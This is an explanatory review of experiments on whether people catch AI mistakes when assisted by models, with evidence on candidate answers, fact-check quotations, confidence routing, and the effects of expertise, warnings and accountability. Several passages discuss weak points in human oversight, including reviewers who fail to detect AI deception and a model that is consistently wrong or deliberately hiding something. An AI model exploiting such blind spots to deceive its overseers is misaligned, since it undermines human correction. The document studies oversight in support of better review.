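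Some raters had no help, while others chose from up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't default to the model's top-ranked answer.

Another group of raters worked through subtasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit the model's answers. The model then either divided any unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

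| Type of help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

The candidate answers made little difference to overall accuracy, and the subtasks improved it modestly. But raters with either kind of help corrected the model far less often. In every 100 questions, unaided raters correctly answered about 13 that the model had got wrong, while raters with help correctly answered only 7 or 8 such questions.

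The same thing happened on questions about safety. When the robot's instructions described an unsafe task in detail, unaided raters wrongly accepted 10.3% of the tasks. Raters with candidate answers wrongly accepted 18.8%, and those with subtasks 15.1%. Raters with help were also more accurate about safe tasks, so they seem to have become more willing to approve tasks in general.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks unaided. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the result. But the assisted group was more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, as one would expect if people were following the model. A group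 that was merely less able would probably have been less accurate in both cases.

"The model was wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when working alone, which wasn't always the advice raters saw. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. This may partly explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers than without help.

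The raters' choices may help explain why they corrected so few errors. On the deception questions, when the correct answer was among the candidates but the model hadn't ranked it first, raters who picked a candidate chose the correct one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which one the model had ranked first. The subtasks also often left raters little to do. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

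In one case, a chatbot told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. The dataset labels this reply deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. The assistant favoured the answer that the reply was truthful. It also offered the correct answer, but began its reason with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw the assistant's answers chose the wrong one, one of them with complete confidence. The hesitant wording may have contributed, since people tend to find hesitant statements less convincing.

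An earlier study from an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had less discouraging results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

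This help had no clear effect on the number of errors people corrected. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates, which should have prevented this habit, but their raters still rarely found the correct alternative.

Xu and colleagues also had a model split questions into subtasks. This helped with questions that divide naturally into parts, such as factual searches, but failed completely at detecting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. A reviewer could therefore answer every subtask correctly without learning anything about whether the AI was being deceptive.

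### Questioning the model

Reviewers can also question the model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that participants did well partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and proposed a simpler explanation, that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. If cross-examination had been the main source of success, one might expect the longer conversations to have gone better.

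This strategy works well for a while. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and defers to the model on the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on both groups of questions. Together they get 80% right, five points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, they get 96%, and the person adds only one point. The person never has to recognise a bad argument, so this success is weak evidence of how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

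The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning the model was useful. The pattern was also absent from Bowman's other task, which asked about stories too long to read in the time allowed. Participants in that task had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but they still did better with the model than the model did alone.

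Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would be less useful. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded their own guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. The researchers suggested tactics such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

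Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. But the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by asking once and copying the reply.

Participants were right on about 82% of the questions that the model had answered correctly, and on 38% (72 of 192) of those it had answered wrongly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. So some people can find errors by questioning a model. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would be harder with a model that was wrong but consistent, or one that was deliberately hiding something.

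### Hearing the case for both answers

Half of these participants also read two arguments from the model before the conversation, one for each possible answer. A reviewer who reads only the argument for the model's preferred answer may never think of the objections. Earlier research had also found that considering the opposite view can reduce this kind of bias.

The arguments made people more sceptical. Those who saw them moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. The second result needs repeating, because the researchers hadn't planned to test accuracy separately on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, 73% of their answers were correct, compared with 69% for people who hadn't seen the arguments. That difference could be due to chance, and neither group beat the model's 75%.

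The probabilities that people gave were less accurate with the arguments. Their average Brier score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 without them. (These scores probably add the squared errors for both answers, which would make them twice as large as scores on the formula used earlier.)

People could catch more errors and still have a worse Brier score because most of the model's answers were right. On the earlier formula, someone who always gives the model's answer a 75% chance, when it is right 75% of the time, scores 0.188. Someone who always gives it 60% scores 0.21. General scepticism slightly worsens the score on each of the many right answers, and this can outweigh the improvement on the few wrong ones. The sceptical reviewer may still be preferable if accepting an error is much worse than doubting a correct answer.

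Jain and colleagues tried something similar with fact-checking, showing raters two full analyses of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The raters' accuracy barely changed, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Seeing opposing arguments may keep people from following a single persuasive one, but there is little evidence yet that it helps them work out which is right.

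### Researching an answer after reading it

Participants in the first experiment couldn't look anything up, so Recchia and colleagues let people do their own research in the next one. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on much the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

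Half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. If the task was to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, for instance, the model might suggest looking up the Lojban words that distinguished them. The questions didn't help, as people who had them got 73% of the answers right and people without them got 74%.

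Weak research questions were probably part of the problem. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 answers the model had got wrong, and judged that only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Among the questions the model had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%. If a model can't identify its own mistakes, it may not be able to direct a reviewer to them.

Research made people more confident in correct answers on average, but when the model's answer was wrong, research made them more confident in that too. The shorter published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes some of the participants' explanations. One participant had found nothing that specifically disputed the model's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another found the legal question too difficult and leaned towards the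 model's answer because the model was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Misleading evidence will sometimes make even a careful researcher surer of a wrong answer, but over many wrong answers, good use of informative evidence should lower people's average confidence in them. The participants' average confidence rose instead, so they probably gave too much weight to details that fitted the model's answer, or to their own failure to find a contradiction.

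The experiment can't show how much of this came from seeing the answer first, because all 106 people read the model's answer before doing their research. The result is also based on only 12 wrong answers in specialised subjects. For some of these, the pages a non-expert could find may have been misleading.

A separate group of ten people did the research without an AI answer and got 73% right, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment. Two of the ten did better than everyone in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly everyone in it. This may reflect large differences in research skill, but the group is too small to show whether people would do better without the AI's answer.

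### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also find evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from replies the chatbot Gemini gave to users. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Because the output always had the same parts, the researchers could show raters some parts and hide others.

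They compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. All raters could do their own research online. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
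| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than without help |
| All of these, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Clearly lower than without help |

Only the search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence also made people less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong, even though the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated and nearly all were low for those sentences.

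Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, so the selection was probably what helped. The assistant had done the tedious work of finding relevant passages, and raters still had to decide what the passages showed. The AI may also reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. If it found the right page but misread it, a person who sees only the quotation can still reach the right conclusion.

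This is the most constructive result among these studies, but it isn't secure. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and with that many tests, one result as strong as the improvement in overall accuracy with quotations (p = 0.023) could easily arise by chance. The improvement also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy over the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

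One possible reason is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. If so, quotations may be most useful to new reviewers, or on subjects where evidence is hard to find. The experiment also didn't test whether quotations help when the fact-checker is confidently wrong, because the comparison included only sentences where it was unsure of its verdict. An AI that has confidently misunderstood a claim might select quotations that support its mistake.

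The result fits what happened to Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who looked for evidence after reading a fully argued answer. People seem to use evidence better when nobody has told them what it should prove. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Checking one factual sentence, for instance, is much easier than answering a question about surgery. Jain and colleagues' comparison of different versions of the same output is better evidence that the verdict itself harms reviewers' judgment.

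### Letting confidence decide who answers

Instead of helping people with every item, a developer can keep the AI's answer where the AI is likely to be right and ask a person about the rest. This is called routing, and it usually relies on the AI's confidence. Its effect on accuracy, compared with using the AI alone, is

gain = corrections − new errors

Here, corrections are the share of all items sent to a person who gets them right when the AI got them wrong. New errors are the share sent to a person who gets them wrong when the AI got them right. Routing therefore has to find items that the AI gets wrong and people get right, not just items that the AI gets wrong.

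Jain and colleagues achieved a modest gain by using people's verdicts where their AI fact-checker was least confident. Across all the sentences, the AI was right on 87.7%, and the majority verdict of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while people were right on 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked a confidence cut-off that worked well on the same sentences.

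Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters saw quotations. But the researchers collected those ratings later than the unaided ones, from people with more practice, so the quotations may not explain the whole increase. Unaided raters in the final round, who had even more practice, brought combined accuracy to 90.3%.

Even here, routing missed many errors. The AI made about 236 mistakes over the full set of sentences. About 125 of them were on sentences that never went to a person because the AI was confident, so better reviewers or better assistance couldn't have corrected them.

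The gains in the other two studies were smaller. Xu and colleagues' model was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions. Routing raised this to 69.3%, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance, yet people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. Shi and colleagues' best routing rule for Sonnet and unaided raters raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0% on their test questions. Always choosing the right source would have given 79.1%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

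Routing questions by the AI's confidence recovers so little partly because the questions an AI is unsure about are often hard for people too. Xu and colleagues' raters were 19 points less accurate than the model overall, so sending them a question usually risked more accuracy than it could gain. It therefore made sense for the routing rules to keep the model's answer on about 93% to 99% of questions, but this left very little room for improvement.

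Models also make many of their mistakes confidently. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Shi and colleagues measured confidence by asking a model the same question five times and checking how often its answers matched. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people had got right. The raters also agreed with each other on these questions, so they and the AI tied in confidence. The routing rule resolved ties in favour of the AI, so it kept the wrong answer every time.

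People's confidence doesn't solve the problem. Agreement among Shi and colleagues' three raters separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Sonnet's stated confidence did (AUC 0.64 versus 0.73). Better calibration may not help either, because rescaling a model's confidence leaves the questions ranked in much the same order, and routing depends mainly on that order.

Routing might still work better with a signal that identifies particular kinds of mistake, since people and AI seem to have different strengths. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. But when Shi and colleagues had a language model route questions using such patterns, routing did about as well as the AI or people alone. The patterns from one set of tasks apparently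 didn't carry over to another.

Assistance can also undermine routing. Shi and colleagues' raters reported higher confidence when they worked through subtasks, so the routing rule chose their answers more often, even though they were more likely to repeat the model's mistakes. When raters were given candidate answers, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate on questions the model got wrong than with unaided raters. There was little benefit to offset this loss, because the system already used the model's own answer on most questions, and help that mainly leads people to agree with the model adds almost nothing there.

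## Whether expertise, training, incentives or reminders protect reviewers

Reviewers often correct fewer errors when they have an AI assistant, so an organisation might do better to focus on the reviewers. It could hire experts, train people to question AI, pay them for accuracy, hold them accountable or remind them that AI makes mistakes. Any of these might lower the false-acceptance rate, but that rate might also fall if reviewers just rejected more work, whether good or bad.

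The reviewer in the first example accepts 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. If this reviewer grows suspicious and sends back a random tenth of the outputs that would otherwise have passed, the false-acceptance rate falls to 63%. But the reviewer now rejects 14.5% of right outputs instead of 5%, and is no better at telling the two apart. To show that a protection improves detection, a study has to include right outputs as well as wrong ones.

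### Experienced radiologists

The best evidence that expertise helps comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

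| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others on those mammograms, so they weren't just more suspicious in general. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI gets right would hardly notice their advantage.

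Even the very experienced radiologists, however, were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. The sample was small, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is a lot for a system in regular use. People tend to check less when errors are rare, so the same radiologists might catch a smaller share of the errors in practice.

Experts can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own judgments.

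Reviewers can become much too confident if they treat the AI's judgement as independent of their own. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist's reading alone would raise the odds of disease to 3 to 1, and so would the AI's prediction alone. If the two were independent, together they would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the radiologist and the AI are both reacting to the same faint shadow, the odds are still close to 3 to 1, or 75%.

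### Skill that goes unused

Professionals doing the same job can differ widely in skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a study by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and found that scores varied a great deal. The people with the highest scores tended to agree most with facial-recognition algorithms about which faces looked alike. Dobolyi argues that organisations should measure how good a person is at the task, just as they would test an AI model.

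That seems right, but the study measured how often people agreed with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' errors they caught. Skilled people and good algorithms will often agree just because both are usually right. A police force needs to know how often a skilled reviewer rejects a false match, and a reviewer with high overall agreement could be rejecting most false matches or hardly any.

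Skill also doesn't help reviewers who don't use it. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, recall the case of two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, conferences on machine learning and computer security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. They had all passed peer review, in fields where many reviewers must know that language models invent references.

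Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain these cases. Most likely nobody looked the references up, and many peer reviewers wouldn't consider it their job to check every one. These cases don't show how confident the reviewers were, or how many invented references other lawyers and reviewers caught.

Lack of time is part of the problem. Naito describes research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. More senior examiners presumably know more, but they become more lenient because they have less time to use their knowledge.

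### Teachers who left a wrong mark standing

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals will overrule an error that is easy to see. The study showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled as correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous.

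The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what mark the exercise deserved. They measured how far each teacher's answer was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's suggestion |
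|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected less of the error in an overly harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. Attributing the mark to an AI made no reliable difference when it was too generous.

Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news article about the study, reports the opposite, that experts overrule a harsh AI more readily than a harsh colleague. The name of the measure, the "grading fairness gap", probably caused the mistake. A 22% larger gap may sound like a larger correction, but the gap is the difference that remains between the teacher's mark and the fair one, so a larger gap means a smaller correction.

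Goulas and colleagues' headline figure of 22% is based on a statistical estimate of 0.30 points, which allows for differences between the teachers such as their subject, their county and how generously they usually mark. The averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, which is 14% of the gap for a colleague's suggestion.

The suggested mark itself may have distorted teachers' marking more than the AI label did. Even when the harsh mark had supposedly come from a colleague, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark, almost half of the original error. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of that gap may reflect teachers' own views of what the answers deserved.

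Familiarity with technology didn't seem to protect teachers. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clear among those who rated their technological skills highly, as well as among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those in the humanities. It was small and uncertain among the rest. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of these differences between groups could be due to chance.

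Their explanation for the main result is less convincing. They argue that teachers deferred to the harsh AI mainly because they thought it was competent, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, even when the mark was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly justify a decision they had already made.

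The study shows that professionals may fail to correct an error even when the evidence against it is in front of them. It can't show whether expertise protects reviewers, because all the participants were teachers and the task required little more than counting correct answers.

### Doctors trained to question AI

Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had the model's original recommendations, and the other half had versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

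| Measure | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is one group's average score minus the other's. The adjusted difference, the trial's main result, is a statistical model's estimate of the effect of flawed advice with other differences held constant. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance could easily have made one group slightly stronger. If the doctors given flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others when both groups had the same advice, the raw difference would understate the harm by that amount. The two figures don't conflict, because the raw difference falls within the adjusted one's 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points.

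Both figures probably understate the harm from each piece of wrong advice, because they average over six cases and only three contained errors. If doctors did equally well on the other three, a 14-point drop overall means a drop of about 28 points on the three with errors.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It does not show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take the course and others not to, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

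Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source may have this effect. Doctors might go wrong just as often after reading a mistaken note from a senior colleague, and the trial did not test this. The teachers' results partly support the objection, since the teachers also left much of a colleague's error uncorrected. But the objection concerns the cause of the harm more than its size. A hospital that relies on trained doctors to catch an AI's mistakes still has reason to worry, even if they would miss a colleague's mistakes too.

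### Reminders that AI makes mistakes

Warning reviewers about AI errors costs much less than putting them through a course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether each patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image of tissue. An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images, and it was wrong on the ten that had one particular mixture of colours.

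There were only two possible answers, so the error rate on these ten images is also the false-acceptance rate.

| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | False-acceptance rate | Rate without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 (175 students) | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
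| 3 (243 people online) | The same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

The first two experiments look encouraging. In the first, the warning didn't make participants noticeably worse on images where the AI was right, so they hadn't simply started rejecting more of its advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors instead of its accuracy helps. That goes beyond the evidence, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

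The third experiment repeated the second, following a plan the researchers had published in advance, and the warning made no significant difference while people were using the AI. The warned and unwarned groups both did far worse than a third group that worked without AI, which got 4% of the same images wrong. Participants could therefore do the task well, and most of their errors came from following bad advice.

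After the first 60 images, the researchers switched the AI off. On new images of the same kind, people who had seen the warning made errors 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't and 6% for those who had never had AI help. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from absorbing the AI's bias, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI, while the warned group didn't. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't significant, so the benefit remains uncertain.

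Participants learned that the AI was unreliable without needing the warning, but a reviewer who knows how often an AI is wrong still doesn't know which of its answers to reject. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. In the first experiment, the unwarned students estimated the AI's error rate most accurately and still accepted the most errors.

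A reminder attached to a particular answer might do more than a general one. A registered trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, combines the two. Doctors using ChatGPT-5.1 see a figure for its general accuracy and a colour-coded signal of confidence for each case. The registry entry describes a plan for 50 doctors and gives no results, so it isn't evidence that the nudge works. If doctors who see both kinds of information catch more errors, the trial also can't show which kind helped.

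### Paying for accuracy

Financial incentives have helped little so far. They only partly reversed the fall in "I don't know" answers in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, and a bonus for accurate self-assessment didn't stop the Aalto participants who used ChatGPT from overestimating their scores. Neither study tested paying reviewers to find errors in finished work. Le and Kunz cite more hopeful research by Haduong and Smith, in which higher stakes made people examine AI recommendations more closely and decide more accurately.

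One reason payment has weak effects is that it can make people try harder but can't give them knowledge they lack. People who have never seen a film can't work out the colour of a uniform in it by trying harder, though they can admit that they don't know.

Another reason is that the reward for checking may be tiny. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 for each correct verdict, 5% of outputs are wrong, and a careful check would catch half of the wrong ones. Even if checking never leads the reviewer to reject good work, it adds only 0.05 × 0.5 × $1, or 2.5 cents, to the expected pay for each output. Few people would spend ten minutes checking for that, and the gain shrinks as the AI improves.

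### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

Reviewers might check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. Le and Kunz tested this in six experiments with 1,370 people. In the first, participants played marketing staff and reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two contradicted the client's instructions, one by claiming that the shop never closed. The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly and be ready to justify their decisions to a manager, who would review the posts. They told others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

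Participants who felt less accountable also described themselves as more complacent about checking. More complacent participants were more likely to accept the two wrong posts. Complacency had no clear connection with accepting the two correct posts, so it seems to reflect missed errors rather than a general willingness to approve.

This evidence for accountability is weaker than it looks. Feeling accountable had no significant effect on people's decisions apart from its link with complacency. The analysis also seems to have used how accountable people said they felt, not which instructions they received. Conscientious people probably feel more accountable and check more carefully whatever their instructions, so the link doesn't show that the instructions reduced complacency.

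Even taken at face value, the estimates imply a small effect. In the first experiment, the stricter instructions raised the average rating of how accountable people felt from 5.63 to 6.07. That increase would lower a person's chance of accepting the post about opening hours from 50% to about 48%. In the third experiment, which used a promotional email, the instructions raised the rating much more, from 3.56 to 6.32, which would lower a 50% chance of acceptance to about 43%.

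In one of the experiments, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback that wrongly said customers liked the colour options. Those with more years in retail were no less likely to accept it. People who considered themselves readier to use AI were more likely to accept it, and so were people with more experience of AI in the email experiment. The first experiment found no such pattern for wrong posts. Still, the retail and email results, along with those for technologically confident teachers, are a reason not to choose reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI.

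The last three experiments focused on attitudes, such as people's willingness to check the AI's output. Low accountability was most strongly associated with complacency when the task was complicated and the workload heavy. Complacent people were less willing to check when their work was part of a team effort. They were also more inclined to trust wrong output when their employer judged them on following procedures, but not when it judged them on results. If that holds in real workplaces, a compulsory checklist could make reviewers feel they had done their duty without making them check more carefully.

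Only the first experiment included any correct output. In the other five, a participant who rejected everything would have made no mistakes, so those experiments can't distinguish better detection from greater caution.

### Better detection or more caution

Of these protections, long experience has the best evidence of improving error detection, because the most experienced radiologists caught more errors without doing worse elsewhere. It also takes the longest to acquire, and it may not help reviewers who lack the time to use it or who work outside their field. Warning reviewers about the AI's error rate may also help them catch errors, but relying on a warning is unwise because the effect of the general warning failed to replicate.

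The evidence is inconclusive on whether training, payment and accountability help reviewers detect errors or only make them more cautious. An organisation could test one of these measures fairly cheaply by introducing it for a random selection of its reviewers, then comparing how many wrong and how many right outputs each group rejects.

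## Harder text, delayed judgement and answering first

Training, payment and accountability aim to make reviewers more capable or more careful. Education researchers have also tried changing the cues that people judge by. If an answer seems right because it is easy to read or still in view, a harder-to-read font or a delay before judging might give readers a more accurate sense of what they know. Reviewers can also work out their own answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers have tested this third remedy on people working with AI far more than the other two, and later results have been less promising than early ones.

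### Harder text

*Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* (2010), by Oppenheimer, Diemand-Yauman and Vaughan, reported that people learn more from text that is awkward to read. (The 2011 journal version lists Diemand-Yauman first.) Volunteers who studied facts about invented aliens in Comic Sans or Bodoni later remembered more than those who studied them in Arial. Awkward fonts on slides and handouts also seemed to help school pupils. The proposed explanation was that difficulty makes people think harder about what they read.

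Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, ran three close replications of the alien experiment and found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts in any of them. They also point out that the original fonts were unusual as well as hard to read, and may have helped by standing out. That benefit would probably fade once every document used the same odd font.

*Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined results from 25 articles, covering 3,135 participants. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

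| Outcome | Effect of harder text (d) |
|---|---|
| Recall of the text | −0.01 |
| Applying it to new problems | 0.03 |
| Judgements of learning | −0.43 |
| Study time | 0.52 |

Harder text had almost no effect on learning but clearly lowered confidence. A d of −0.43 means the average person with the harder text rated their learning lower than about two-thirds of those with the easy text did. The recall figure is less reliable than the others because the analysis includes at least two results with the wrong sign, one in each direction.

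Lowering confidence with a hard-to-read font could improve an overconfident reviewer's calibration, but it would make a well-calibrated reviewer underconfident. The font is equally hard to read on right and wrong outputs, so there is no obvious reason it would help reviewers tell them apart.

Harder text could still help if it made people reason more carefully. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people did better on trick questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle when the print was hard to read. Answering such questions is closer to review than memorising facts about aliens is, because the reader has to notice that an attractive answer is wrong. But *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) reported a failed replication, which The Learning Scientists, a website about research on learning, highlighted in 2016.

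No published study seems to have tested whether hard-to-read fonts help people review AI output. The existing evidence gives little reason to expect a benefit, and reviewers who spend longer deciphering the words may have less time to check the sources.

### Waiting before judging

The evidence for delaying judgement is much stronger, at least for memory. In 1991, Nelson and Dunlosky asked people to study word pairs and predict whether they would recall them, either straight after each pair or some minutes later. The later predictions distinguished far better between the pairs people would remember and those they would forget. Rhodes and Tauber's 2011 meta-analysis confirmed the advantage, and is the source of the correlations that Fraundorf and colleagues cite.

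The usual explanation involves working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A learner who has just read "kittens–cats" still has "cats" in mind, so producing it takes no effort and is weak evidence that they will remember it next week. Ten minutes and thirty pairs later, the learner sees only "kittens" and has to retrieve "cats" from long-term memory, as in the final test. Whether they succeed is therefore good evidence of how they will do on that test.

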